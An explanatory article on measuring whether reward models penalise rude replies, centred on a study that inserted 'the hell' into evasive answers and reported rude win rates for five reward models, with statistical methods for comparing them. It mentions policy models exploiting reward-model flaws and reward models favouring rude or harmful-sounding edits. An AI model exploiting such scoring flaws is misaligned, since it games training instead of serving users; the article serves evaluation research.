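# Whether reward models penalise rude or disrespectful phrasing

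## What a reward model scores, and what it means to penalise rudeness

A reward model is a computer model, usually a modified language model, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The number predicts how much people would like the response, and higher means better. Chatbot developers build reward models to grade responses during training because people cannot grade every one. It therefore matters whether an insult or a curse lowers the number.

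In the main use of reward models, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, a language model in training (the policy model) writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a policy model trained to maximise the score without limit ends up exploiting the score's flaws. In a simpler method, rejection sampling, they draw several responses to a prompt and keep the high scorers as new training examples. Reward models can also select among several responses after training, when the chatbot is answering users. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) lists this "best-of-n" sampling among their common uses. Much reinforcement learning now rewards answers that a program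 can check, such as solutions to maths problems, but the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 still ends with a stage that uses preference reward models for general requests.

In all of these uses, when a rude response outscores a civil one, the rude response is kept or reinforced. Whether chatbots become ruder as a result also depends on how often the policy model writes anything rude.

### From human choices to a score

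Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with the one a person judged better labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. OpenAI then removed a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, and used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train the model to output a single number instead.

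What connects the numbers to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The sigmoid function turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a person would pick A about 82% of the time. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when A scores 3 points higher.

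Training runs this calculation in reverse, from choices to scores. The scores start out more or less arbitrary. For each pair, the algorithm computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the person chose A in the example, the loss is about 0.20. If the person chose B, it is about 1.70, and the algorithm pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict the choices. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

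Labellers' choices are noisy. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth, the models correctly predicted the fifth group's choices about 70% of the time. So it is not unusual for a reward model's scores to differ sometimes from a sensible person's choice.

A second gap in the data, probably the more important one for rudeness, is that a label records which response won but not why, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out. The training algorithm has to infer the reasons from what the winning responses tend to have in common. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example that if a large share of the chosen responses are polite, the reward model may give politeness more weight on all prompts, including those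 where tone did not affect the choice.

If both responses in nearly every training pair are civil, the labels carry almost no information about rudeness, and the reward model's score for a rude response is an extrapolation from other patterns. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the more general point that differences between scores are meaningful only for responses, or features of responses, that similar comparisons in the training data connect. Nobody writes a rule for deducting points for insults into a reward model of this kind, so researchers have to measure whether it penalises them.

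### Why one score settles nothing

A reward model's score for a rude response cannot be judged low on its own, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. If 10 is added to both scores in the example above, A has 12.0 and B has 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5 and the prediction is still 82%. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, states the general result that adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The training data therefore cannot determine where zero lies. OpenAI's team had to choose a zero, and shifted the scores so that responses written by its labellers averaged 0.

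Scores for responses to different prompts are not directly comparable. People compare responses to the same prompt, so training uses only the score differences within each prompt, and the zero point can vary between prompts. If a rude response to a cooking question scores 1.2 and a courteous response to a tax question scores −0.4, the difference doesn't show how the model treats rudeness. The scores also aren't probabilities that a response is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that getting such a probability requires an extra calibration step.

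To say that a reward model penalises rudeness is to make a claim about two responses to the same prompt, so it matters which two are compared. Reber and colleagues explain why we can't measure a feature's effect by comparing the average scores of responses that have it with those that don't. In their example, if the responses with negative sentiment in a dataset also have more typos and sloppier formatting, the difference between the averages mixes all of these together, and it can be large even for a reward model that ignores sentiment completely. The same mistake is possible with rudeness, because people who write rudely may also write short or careless answers.

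To isolate the effect of rudeness, we can use a minimal pair, which is two responses that differ in only one feature. For example, someone might ask how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One response is "Blot it, then soak it in cold water." The other is "Blot it, you idiot, then soak it in cold water." Both give the same harmless advice, and only the insult differs. Here, the reward margin is the rude version's score minus the neutral version's score. If the neutral version scores 1.4 and the rude one 0.9, the margin is −0.5, and the reward model has penalised the rudeness.

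A margin of −0.5 is a small penalty. The formula converts it to a probability of about 0.38, which means the reward model predicts that nearly four people in ten would prefer the reply that calls them an idiot. The margin's sign shows whether the model penalises the insult, and its size shows how much.

Real pairs seldom fit the definition of "minimal" exactly, though some come closer than others. Reber and colleagues used a language model to rewrite responses and found that it made other changes too, such as correcting typos when it changed the sentiment. Inserting two words by hand is a much smaller edit, but it still makes the response longer and can make the sentence clumsier.

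### The rude win rate

One pair says little about a reward model's general behaviour, so researchers collect many. The rude win rate is the share of minimal pairs in which the rude version gets the higher score:

rude win rate = (number of pairs with a positive reward margin) / (number of pairs)

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called the "disrespectful perturbation win rate" and reports values from 0.15 to 0.75 for five reward models. A perturbation is an edited version of a response, here one with disrespectful words added.

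On this scale, 0 means the rude version loses every time and 1 means it wins every time. Values in the middle are harder to interpret, because a reward model can get 0.5 in quite different ways.

Rudeness may have no consistent effect on a reward model's scores. The margins between the polite and rude versions are then tiny, such as +0.02 on one pair and −0.01 on the next, and which version scores higher is close to random.

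The reward model could realistically be noisy, with sizeable margins that follow no pattern related to manners. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) edited prompts and responses in ways that should not affect how two responses rank, but the rankings changed anyway. Just swapping the format of the final answer in maths solutions cut one accuracy figure from above 95% to 73%. If such trivial changes can reverse a ranking, some of the rude version's wins may come from the text having changed at all, whatever the added words mean.

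A reward model may also have strong preferences that cancel out. Suppose the rude version scores 2 points higher than the polite one on every casual banter prompt and 2 points lower on every medical question. With equal numbers of both, the polite version wins at a rate of 0.5, although tone strongly affects every score. Researchers can often use the individual margins, but not the rate alone, to tell whether preferences are cancelling out or tone has little effect.

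The rude win rate also does not reflect the size of each win or loss. If the rude version wins nine of ten pairs by 0.1 and loses the tenth by 5, its win rate is 0.9 but its average margin is −0.41. Reber and colleagues aim to estimate the second kind of number, the average change in reward when one attribute of a response changes and everything else stays fixed. Which number is more useful depends on what the scores are for. Someone choosing the better of two responses only needs to know which scores higher. In reinforcement learning the size also matters, because a larger difference in reward has a stronger effect on the policy model's training.

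### Rude, harmful and hateful

People might call an insult, a racist remark and instructions for a crime all "toxic". A test of rudeness has to distinguish between them, since a reward model's scores could change a lot in response to one and hardly at all in response to another.

Rudeness is different from harmfulness. A response about a wine stain could politely advise soaking the shirt in bleach mixed with ammonia, which gives off poisonous gas, while "Blot it, you idiot" is rude but would still save the shirt. Jiang and colleagues separate the two in the attributes they use to edit responses. "Appropriateness" covers language style, politeness and sarcasm, and "harmlessness" covers unsafe, immoral or illegal behaviour. Bias towards particular groups has its own attribute, "neutrality".

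Preference data often doesn't separate rudeness from other faults. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the human preferences in HH-RLHF, a public dataset with a helpful part and a harmless part. For the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to get the chatbot either to help with something like a bank robbery or to use toxic language, then picked the more harmful of two responses. Anthropic mostly let them decide what counted as "harmful", and the resulting label doesn't show whether a response was picked for aiding a crime or for being abusive. For the helpful part, workers picked the more helpful and honest response, a criterion that doesn't specify how much to penalise a correct answer for rudeness.

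The description of "harmless" in OpenAI's labelling instructions for its final evaluations was similarly mixed. It included treating people with kindness and respect, avoiding offensive language, and not giving bad real-world advice. But the labellers also marked each response yes or no on separate tags, including "inappropriate for customer assistant", "denigrates a protected class" and "gives harmful advice". The insult in the wine-stain answer would presumably get only the first of these three tags.

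Hateful language deserves its own category because reward models may have learned to react to particular words. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. In one of the models, the lowest-scoring answers included slurs, words for violent crime and a common expletive. The expletive may have scored low because it is a poor answer to the question rather than because it is rude, since "pathologist" scored almost the same. A minimal pair removes that ambiguity by keeping a sensible answer in both versions. The rude version should also contain no slurs, or the test measures hatefulness and rudeness at once.

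The user's prompt can also be rude, as in "How the hell do I get this stain out?" A reward model might score responses to it differently from responses to a polite prompt, but that would be a finding about prompts. OpenAI's instructions to labellers defined toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text". The labellers rated the input and the output separately because a harsh reply is less surprising when the prompt is harsh too. A user may even ask for abuse, such as a comic roast of a friend, and then the ruder response could deserve the higher score. The rude win rate is easiest to interpret when both versions answer the same prompt and that prompt gives no reason to want an insult.

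## The direct test: adding "the hell" to a neutral reply

The only published rude win rates seem to be the five in the final appendix of a paper that Jiang and colleagues, from Imperial College London and J.P. Morgan, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The paper's main subject is a method for explaining why a reward model scores one response above another. While trying the method on an example about dog fights, the team noticed that one reward model's score for a reply went up when the reply became ruder, so they checked how often that happened.

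### How GPT-4o edited the responses

A reward model gives a score without a reason. One way to look for the reason is to change one thing about a response, score it again, and see whether its ranking against the competing response changes. If making an answer vaguer reverses the ranking, vagueness probably mattered a good deal to the original score, and less if the ranking stays the same. Jiang and colleagues call an edit that reverses the ranking a counterfactual and one that doesn't a semifactual.

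They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write the edits. To list the ways a response can change, they first gave GPT-4o pairs of responses with their scores and asked which qualities might explain the difference in scores. Its answers contained 27 qualities, most often clarity, relevance and harmlessness. Appropriateness came 14th, even though the team had given it as an example in the prompt. That would make sense if the two responses in most pairs were about equally polite. The team then merged similar qualities, compared the result with the lists in earlier datasets, and settled on 15 "attributes".

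GPT-4o edited each response in two steps:

1. It read the user's prompt, both responses and their scores. For each of the 15 attributes, it picked out the words in the response that were relevant to that attribute.
2. Taking one attribute at a time, it rewrote the response to be better or worse on that attribute, centring the changes on the words from the first step.

This gave 15 edited versions of each response, or 30 for each pair. GPT-4o made the higher-scoring response worse and the lower-scoring response better, because those edits are the most likely to reverse the ranking. So GPT-4o had instructions to make a response less polite only when the reward model already favoured it. Jiang and colleagues use "chosen" for the response that the reward model scores higher, whichever one the human labeller picked.

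The most relevant attribute here is "appropriateness", which includes politeness. The instructions describe the attribute and tell GPT-4o to make the response worse on it. They don't mention swearing or insults, so the phrase "the hell" came from GPT-4o.

Many of the edits were far from minimal. Jiang and colleagues measured the change in wording with a distance based on the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, which averaged 0.65 on the harmless part of HH-RLHF. They also tried a stricter instruction that allowed changes only at the relevant words, which lowered the distance to 0.48, and a looser one with no limit on changes, which raised it to 0.81. They kept the middle version because the strict one produced fewer reversals. That trade is reasonable for explaining a ranking, but it means we can't treat an arbitrary "appropriateness" edit as a test of rudeness alone, though the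 edits that insert "the hell" come much closer.

The attributes made the edits more informative. GPT-4o's edits produced at least one reversal for each of the two responses in 69% of the comparisons from the harmless part, compared with 22% when the team just asked it for random changes.

### Flip rate and rude win rate

The paper's main measure is each attribute's preference flip rate, the share of comparisons in which the edit reverses the reward model's ranking of the two responses. It is easily confused with the rude win rate, but the two can give completely different impressions of the same reward model.

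Call the favoured response A, the competing response B, and the rude edit of the favoured response A′. Then:

- the edit is a flip if r(A′) < r(B)
- the edit is a rude win if r(A′) > r(A)

The flip rate compares the edit with the competing response, and the rude win rate compares it with its own original. Suppose a reward model gives a polite refusal 1.5 and gives the competing response, which helps the user do something harmful, −1.0. Here are three scores that the rude refusal might get:

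| Score of the rude refusal | Flip? | Rude win? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | No | No |
| −1.4 | Yes | No |

The rudeness raised the score in the first row and lowered it by a full point in the second. The flip rate counts both as "no flip". Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their method, noting that a semifactual can score between the two original responses or above both.

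When the edit is to A, the favoured response, it can't be both a flip and a rude win, because a version that outscores A also outscores B. The two rates therefore can't add up to more than 100%. If rude edits caused flips in 10% of comparisons, the rude win rate could still be anything from 0% to 90%. A reward model that slightly penalises rudeness every time would have a low flip rate for appropriateness, and so would one that rewards rudeness every time.

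The flip rate also depends on how close the original scores were. A one-point penalty reverses the ranking if A led B by half a point, but not if it led by two and a half. The rude win rate doesn't have this problem because it doesn't involve B.

For edits to the lower-scoring response, a flip means r(B′) > r(A). GPT-4o's edits were meant to improve these responses, so the flip rate for appropriateness measures how often better manners can make them win. It doesn't test whether rudeness lowers a response's score.

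The flip rates do give a rough profile of each reward model. Jiang and colleagues drew 500 comparisons from each of three datasets: the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the harmless part, and HelpSteer2, which has much longer responses. They kept the comparisons in which three small reward models (pythia, v1 and v2) scored the same response higher, and ranked the 15 attributes by flip rate for each model. For edits to the favoured response on the harmless part, v1 and pythia had fairly similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.68 on a scale where 1 means identical order. v2's ranking correlated only 0.16 with v1's and 0.10 with pythia's. The attributes with the highest flip rates for v2 were harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity (personal or private information) and neutrality, but not appropriateness.

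### One question about dog fights

The team searched for a comparison that was typical of v2's profile. For every comparison in the harmless part, they ranked the 15 attributes by how far each edit moved v2's score in the intended direction, then measured how well that ranking matched v2's overall ranking. One of the best matches involved a question about betting on dog fights. The favoured response avoided answering directly, and the other engaged with the question.

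The search didn't involve rudeness, so nobody picked this example to show v2 rewarding it. But the example is typical only in that the attributes come out in roughly the usual order, so v2 may not treat every rude edit the way it treated these.

Most of v2's scores in the example are sensible. The evasive reply's score fell sharply when GPT-4o rewrote it to encourage discussion of dog fights, and also when the rewrite added something irrelevant. The other response's score rose when GPT-4o rewrote it to argue against the betting. Oddly, v2 scored the evasive reply higher when GPT-4o made it less appropriate or less neutral, though both edits added disrespectful language towards the user. An edit that added incorrect information also raised the score.

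Jiang and colleagues then scored the same edits with two larger and better reward models, LlamaOB and LlamaSW. The results for the two disrespectful edits came apart:

- The appropriateness edit inserted "the hell" into the reply. Like v2, LlamaOB gave it a higher score than the original. The paper doesn't report the same for LlamaSW.
- The neutrality edit called the user an "irresponsible gambler". Both LlamaOB and LlamaSW lowered their scores.

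So LlamaOB rewarded one disrespectful edit and penalised another, in reply to the same question. The penalised edit is a direct insult, whereas "the hell" is a mild expletive that doesn't call the user anything. On this evidence, LlamaOB's higher score for "the hell" doesn't show that it scores abuse higher in general. But these are two edits of one reply, and they differ in more than the kind of disrespect.

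The example also exposed weaknesses in the larger models that were unrelated to rudeness. LlamaSW scored the evasive reply higher when it was changed to claim it could help with the harmful activity. Both larger models, like v2, scored the competing response higher when it gave more detail about how to identify a winning dog.

### The 110 comparisons

To see how common the problem was beyond a single example, Jiang and colleagues searched the edits they had already generated from the harmless part of HH-RLHF. In that data, when a user asks something harmful or sensitive, one of the two responses often dodges the question with something like "What do you mean?" When asked to make such a reply less appropriate, GPT-4o often inserted "the hell", giving "What the hell do you mean?" The team collected the questions where this had happened, which gave them 110 pairs of an evasive reply and the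 same reply with "the hell" added.

These are close to minimal pairs. Both versions answer the same prompt, neither contains a slur or harmful advice, and they differ by only two words. But two words are a large change in so short a reply, since adding "the hell" lengthens "What do you mean?" from four words to six.

All five reward models scored both versions of each reply. The table gives their rude win rates, and the last column gives the number of pairs, calculated from the rounded rates.

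| Short name | Full name | Parameters | Rude win rate | Rude wins out of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia | oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5 | 1.4 billion | 0.75 | 82 or 83 |
| v1 | reward-model-deberta-v3-large | 0.4 billion | 0.51 | 56 |
| v2 | reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2 | 0.4 billion | 0.56 | 62 |
| LlamaOB | Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 8 billion | 0.30 | 33 |
| LlamaSW | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 8 billion | 0.15 | 16 or 17 |

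(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

With pythia, adding "the hell" raised the score in about three pairs out of four. The results for v1 and v2 were close to an even split, and the two models differed by only six pairs, too few to rank them with any confidence. The two Llama-based models usually scored the rude version lower, but even LlamaSW, the best of the five, scored it higher in roughly one pair out of seven.

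Jiang and colleagues published only the rates for these pairs, not the individual reward margins. So we can't tell whether adding "the hell" hardly changed v1's scores or changed them a lot in both directions, or whether the margins were small or large in the 16 or 17 pairs where LlamaSW scored the rude reply higher.

The team also assumed that the polite version is better. They didn't ask people to judge the 110 pairs, and they leave labelling edited responses, by a person or a language model, to future work. The assumption seems safe enough for most purposes, since few developers want a chatbot that answers "What the hell do you mean?" But HH-RLHF's labellers may not have penalised the phrase when the user had just asked for help with something cruel or illegal.

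In all 110 pairs, the user's question is harmful or sensitive, the conversation has a single turn, the reply is evasive, and the rude words are the same. These results therefore don't show how the reward models would score "the hell" in a long answer about tax, or "you idiot" in a short one. They also don't show how much of any change in score is due to disrespect rather than to other effects of adding two words.

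### The five reward models

Three of the reward models Jiang and colleagues tested come from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and were already old at the time. The project uploaded pythia (*oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5*) in April 2023.

It's not entirely clear what data pythia was trained on. Jiang and colleagues say the data didn't include the harmless part of HH-RLHF. But for a larger relative of pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, OpenAssistant lists a training mixture that includes its own conversations in four languages and a tenth of Anthropic's preference data. If pythia's mixture was similar, it may have included a small amount of HH-RLHF.

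The training data for v1 is better documented. The tags on OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large* list three datasets: human comparisons of summaries, human comparisons of answers from WebGPT (an OpenAI system that looked things up on the web), and a synthetic set of instructions and responses. A model probably can't learn much about swearing at users from any of these. v1 may have learned little of anything from the synthetic set, because it picked the right response in 99.94% of held-out pairs from that set. In *Reward model trained from human feedback*, the description published with v1, OpenAssistant's developers suspect that some surface pattern reveals the right response.

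Yet v1 doesn't ignore manners altogether. Jiang and colleagues describe another comparison from the harmless part, in which a user asks about a phone number. The favoured response declines to give out private information, and the competing one tries to find details about the number's owner. When GPT-4o made the favoured response less appropriate, v1's score for it fell below that of the privacy-invading one. The same kind of edit didn't change v2's ranking. On this one question, v1 penalised bad manners too heavily, given that the other response invaded someone's privacy. That makes its even split on "the hell" harder to attribute to complete indifference to tone.

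The second version, v2, has the same architecture as v1 and differs only in its training data. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* lists v1's three datasets plus HH-RLHF. It reports that v2 agrees with the human choice in 69.25% of held-out pairs from Anthropic's data, against 55.62% for v1. So v2 learned something about those conversations, but its rude win rate on the 110 pairs was no lower than v1's.

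OpenAssistant also recommends v2 for detecting potentially toxic responses. In its demonstration, a user who has just left jail asks for suggestions for the future. One reply says it's great to hear about the release, and the other is "Go back to jail you scum". The friendly reply gets the higher score. But the two replies differ in nearly every way, including whether they wish the user well, so v2 could pass this test and still score pairs incorrectly when they differ only by "the hell".

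The other two reward models are larger and more recent. Park and colleagues trained LlamaOB, which the games company NCSOFT distributes. Their OffsetBias project aimed to make automatic evaluators less biased and included a dataset of responses edited to vary in qualities such as correctness and length. Liu and colleagues trained LlamaSW, part of the Skywork series. Jiang and colleagues don't give the training data for either model.

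That gap makes it hard to say why the two models did better. Jiang and colleagues point out that the 8-billion-parameter models beat the smaller ones, but size is only one of several possible explanations. LlamaOB and LlamaSW also differ from the others in their underlying language models and training, and LlamaSW's rate is half of LlamaOB's even though they are the same size. Among the three small models, pythia did worst, although it has more than three times as many parameters as v1 or v2.

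The two larger models, LlamaOB and LlamaSW, ranked 22nd and 7th on RewardBench when Jiang and colleagues wrote the paper. RewardBench is a public benchmark that ranks reward models by how often they pick the better of two responses. LlamaSW was the top model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A high overall rank evidently didn't guarantee that a reward model would always mark down a rude reply.

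Those ranks are now out of date. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces the next generation of the series, and in one set of its results LlamaSW averages 64.7 while a new model of the same size averages 92.8. By March 2026 that new model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). It may well score "What the hell do you mean?" differently from LlamaSW, but a better benchmark average isn't evidence of how it scores that phrase.

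### No repetition so far

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test, either on reward models from 2025 and 2026 or with other rude phrases. Several researchers have used the method or the models for other purposes.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the closest method. It reuses the attribute prompt to search for reward-model failures, adding an instruction that Jiang and colleagues didn't include, to change only the attribute in question. This should produce cleaner pairs, but the prompt calls for a response that is better on the attribute, so for appropriateness it would make responses more courteous rather than ruder.

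*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to propose explanations from the differences between high-scoring and low-scoring responses, rather than starting from a fixed list of attributes. It then checks the proposals with edited responses. Such a system could in principle discover that a reward model favours some rude phrase without anyone having thought to look for it, but this wouldn't measure how often the rude version wins on a fixed set of pairs.

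*One Bias After Another* has the most suitable set of models for repeating the test. It examined v2 alongside three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and one from the Allen Institute for AI, so it could have compared an old reward model directly with its modern counterparts. However, it used mainly reasoning and knowledge benchmarks and looked for other biases.

The missing experiment would take little work, since it needs only a reward model's scores and no access to its inner workings. Running the original 110 pairs through a new reward model means scoring 220 replies, most of them probably a sentence or two long. Trying "you idiot" or "shut up" in place of "the hell" would take a little more work, because it means writing new pairs.

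## How to estimate and compare rude win rates

LlamaSW scored the rude reply higher in about 15% of 110 pairs. Another 110 pairs of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different percentage. Jiang and colleagues published no intervals or significance tests, so the intervals, p-values and sample sizes for rude win rates below are new calculations from their rounded rates.

### How precise the five rates are

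A 95% Wilson interval is the range of true rates that are compatible with an observed one. The true rate is what a reward model would get over an endless supply of similar pairs. The method tries every possible true rate p and keeps those that satisfy:

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of pairs, and the square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. For LlamaSW, the interval includes a true rate of 0.20, because 0.15 is only 1.3 standard errors away from it, but excludes a true rate of 0.25, which is 2.4 standard errors away.

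The simpler textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when the rate is close to 0 or 1. If a reward model had no rude wins in 20 pairs, that interval would have zero width, which would wrongly imply that 20 pairs are enough to show the model never prefers the rude version. The Wilson interval would run from 0 to 0.16. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for similar data, where each minimal pair gives one right or wrong answer.

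| Model | Rude wins out of 110 | Rude win rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| pythia | 82 or 83 | 0.75 | 0.66–0.82 |
| v1 | 56 | 0.51 | 0.42–0.60 |
| v2 | 62 | 0.56 | 0.47–0.65 |
| LlamaOB | 33 | 0.30 | 0.22–0.39 |
| LlamaSW | 16 or 17 | 0.15 | 0.10–0.23 |

The intervals for v1 and v2 include 0.5, so the data don't show that either model prefers one version. They don't show that the models are neutral either, since v2's true rate could be as high as 0.65. If that rate were 0.56, a test would need about 540 pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 0.5. Of the other three models, Pythia favours the rude version on pairs like these, and both Llama-based models favour the original.

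### Comparing two models on the same pairs

The intervals for LlamaOB and LlamaSW overlap slightly, between 0.22 and 0.23. The overlap doesn't rule out a difference between the two models, because the intervals don't account for both models having scored the same replies.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare testing two models on the same items to testing the same patients before and after a treatment. Chance variation from items that are hard for both models cancels out when we subtract one model's score from the other's. In their example, two versions of a language model each answer about half the questions correctly, and on a tenth of the questions only one of them is right. Treating the two results as independent would make the difference in scores look about 2.2 times as uncertain as it is.

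McNemar's test, from 1947, uses the pairing. It sets aside every pair on which the two models agree and counts the rest:

- b is the number of pairs where only the first model prefers the rude version
- c is the number where only the second model does

If the models have the same true rate, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. When there are few disagreements, the binomial distribution gives the p-value exactly. When there are more, most researchers compare the statistic (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches from the exact version to this approximation at 25 disagreements.

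We know how many rude wins each model had, but not which pairs they came from. The totals therefore limit the possible values of b and c without determining them. The table below gives exact p-values for several possible overlaps, taking LlamaSW's total as 17.

| Models compared | Rude wins in common | Only the first model | Only the second model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaOB and LlamaSW | 0 | 33 | 17 | 0.03 |
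| LlamaOB and LlamaSW | 8 | 25 | 9 | 0.009 |
| LlamaOB and LlamaSW | 17 | 16 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| v2 and v1 | 8 | 54 | 48 | 0.62 |
| v2 and v1 | 55 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| v2 and v1 | 56 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

The p-value for LlamaOB and LlamaSW is highest if there is no overlap, when it is about 0.03 (or 0.02 if LlamaSW had 16 rude wins). On its own, this comparison is therefore significant at the usual 0.05 level whatever the overlap.

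For v1 and v2, the test could give almost any result. The difference would pass the test only if v2 preferred the rude version in every pair where v1 did, and one exception would raise the p-value to 0.07. The individual scores would settle this, and there are only 1,100 of them, two for each pair and model. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* comes with the raw scores of all 19 models on every pair, so anyone can redo its comparisons without running the models.

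### Ten comparisons at once

Comparing every pair of five models takes ten tests. If all the models had the same true rate and the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05 by luck.

The Holm correction keeps that chance below 5%, even when the tests aren't independent. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, here ten, the next smallest by nine, and so on. Once a result is above 0.05, that comparison and all the ones after it are treated as not significant.

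Suppose that every comparison has its least favourable overlap. Six of the ten still pass:

- LlamaSW has a lower rate than pythia, v1 and v2.
- LlamaOB has a lower rate than pythia and v2.
- v1 has a lower rate than pythia.

The seventh smallest p-value, for v1 and LlamaOB, is 0.02. Multiplying it by four gives 0.08, and the procedure stops there. The comparison between LlamaOB and LlamaSW therefore fails too, although it would pass if the two models had at least seven rude wins in common. That much overlap is plausible, since a rude reply that wins under one reward model may well win under another.

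The number of comparisons to correct for depends on what the researchers set out to test. A comparison of LlamaOB with LlamaSW needs no correction if it was the only one planned, but it does if the researchers chose it after seeing all five rates. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports Holm-adjusted results both for all 40 of its tests and for the 28 specified in writing beforehand.

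### Near-identical replies

The calculations so far treat the 110 pairs as independent, but they may not be, because many of the evasive replies could be nearly identical. If a reward model scores "What the hell do you mean?" above the other reply after one question about stealing, it will probably do the same after the next, so the second pair adds less evidence than an independent pair would.

Statisticians call this clustering. If the pairs come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then:

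effective number of pairs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 110 pairs consisted of 22 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 37 independent pairs. LlamaSW's interval would widen to 0.07–0.30 and LlamaOB's to 0.18–0.46. Both would still be below 0.5 and pythia's above it, but the p-values for comparisons between models would no longer be reliable.

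The real correlation could be higher or lower. The reward model also takes the question as input, so identical replies to different questions can get different results. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many different wordings their replies contain.

If we had the individual scores, we could avoid guessing by drawing whole groups at random, with replacement, recalculating the rate each time, and taking the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. Adding more copies of the same reply would narrow this range only a little. In the example, 22 groups could never give more precision than 44 independent pairs, however large each group became.

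### Tied scores

Two versions of a reply can also get the same score, partly because of rounding. Developers often run models in 16-bit arithmetic. In one common format, bfloat16, scores between 4 and 8 come in steps of about 0.03, so a smaller difference can disappear.

The rude win rate defined earlier counts only positive margins, so a tie counts against the rude version. A reward model that always gave the same score with and without "the hell" would have a rude win rate of 0, the same as a model that always penalises the phrase.

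One solution is to count a tie as half a win, which gives the indifferent model 0.5. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses this rule when a language model judges which of two responses is better. Another is to leave ties out, but then their number needs reporting too. With 50 rude wins, 50 losses and 10 ties, the strict rule gives 0.45 and the other two give 0.50. Jiang and colleagues don't mention ties. If there were several, the models' rates would be higher under either alternative, except that a rate of 0 would stay at 0 if ties were left out.

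### How many pairs a new test needs

Suppose a developer hopes that a new reward model has cut the rude win rate from 0.15 to 0.10. If each model scores its own separate set of pairs, the number of pairs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 0.15 and 0.10, each model needs about 680 pairs. With only 110 pairs each, that chance would be about 20%.

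Giving both models the same pairs can reduce the number considerably. Kübler and colleagues show that the chance of detecting a difference then depends on its size, the number of pairs, and how often the two models disagree. For a two-sided test, their formula gives roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of pairs on which the models disagree) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the new model's rude wins are all among the old model's, their results differ on only 5% of pairs, and about 160 pairs are enough. If half of the new model's rude wins are among the old model's, the results differ on 15% of pairs, and the test needs about 470. If the two models' rude wins are unrelated, the test needs about 690 pairs, so pairing doesn't reduce the number needed.

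Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing examples on which the two models are unlikely to disagree, because they add work without helping the comparison. This makes sense for choosing between two reward models, but it would distort the rude win rate itself, which depends on how many easy pairs are in the test.

### Win rate and average margin

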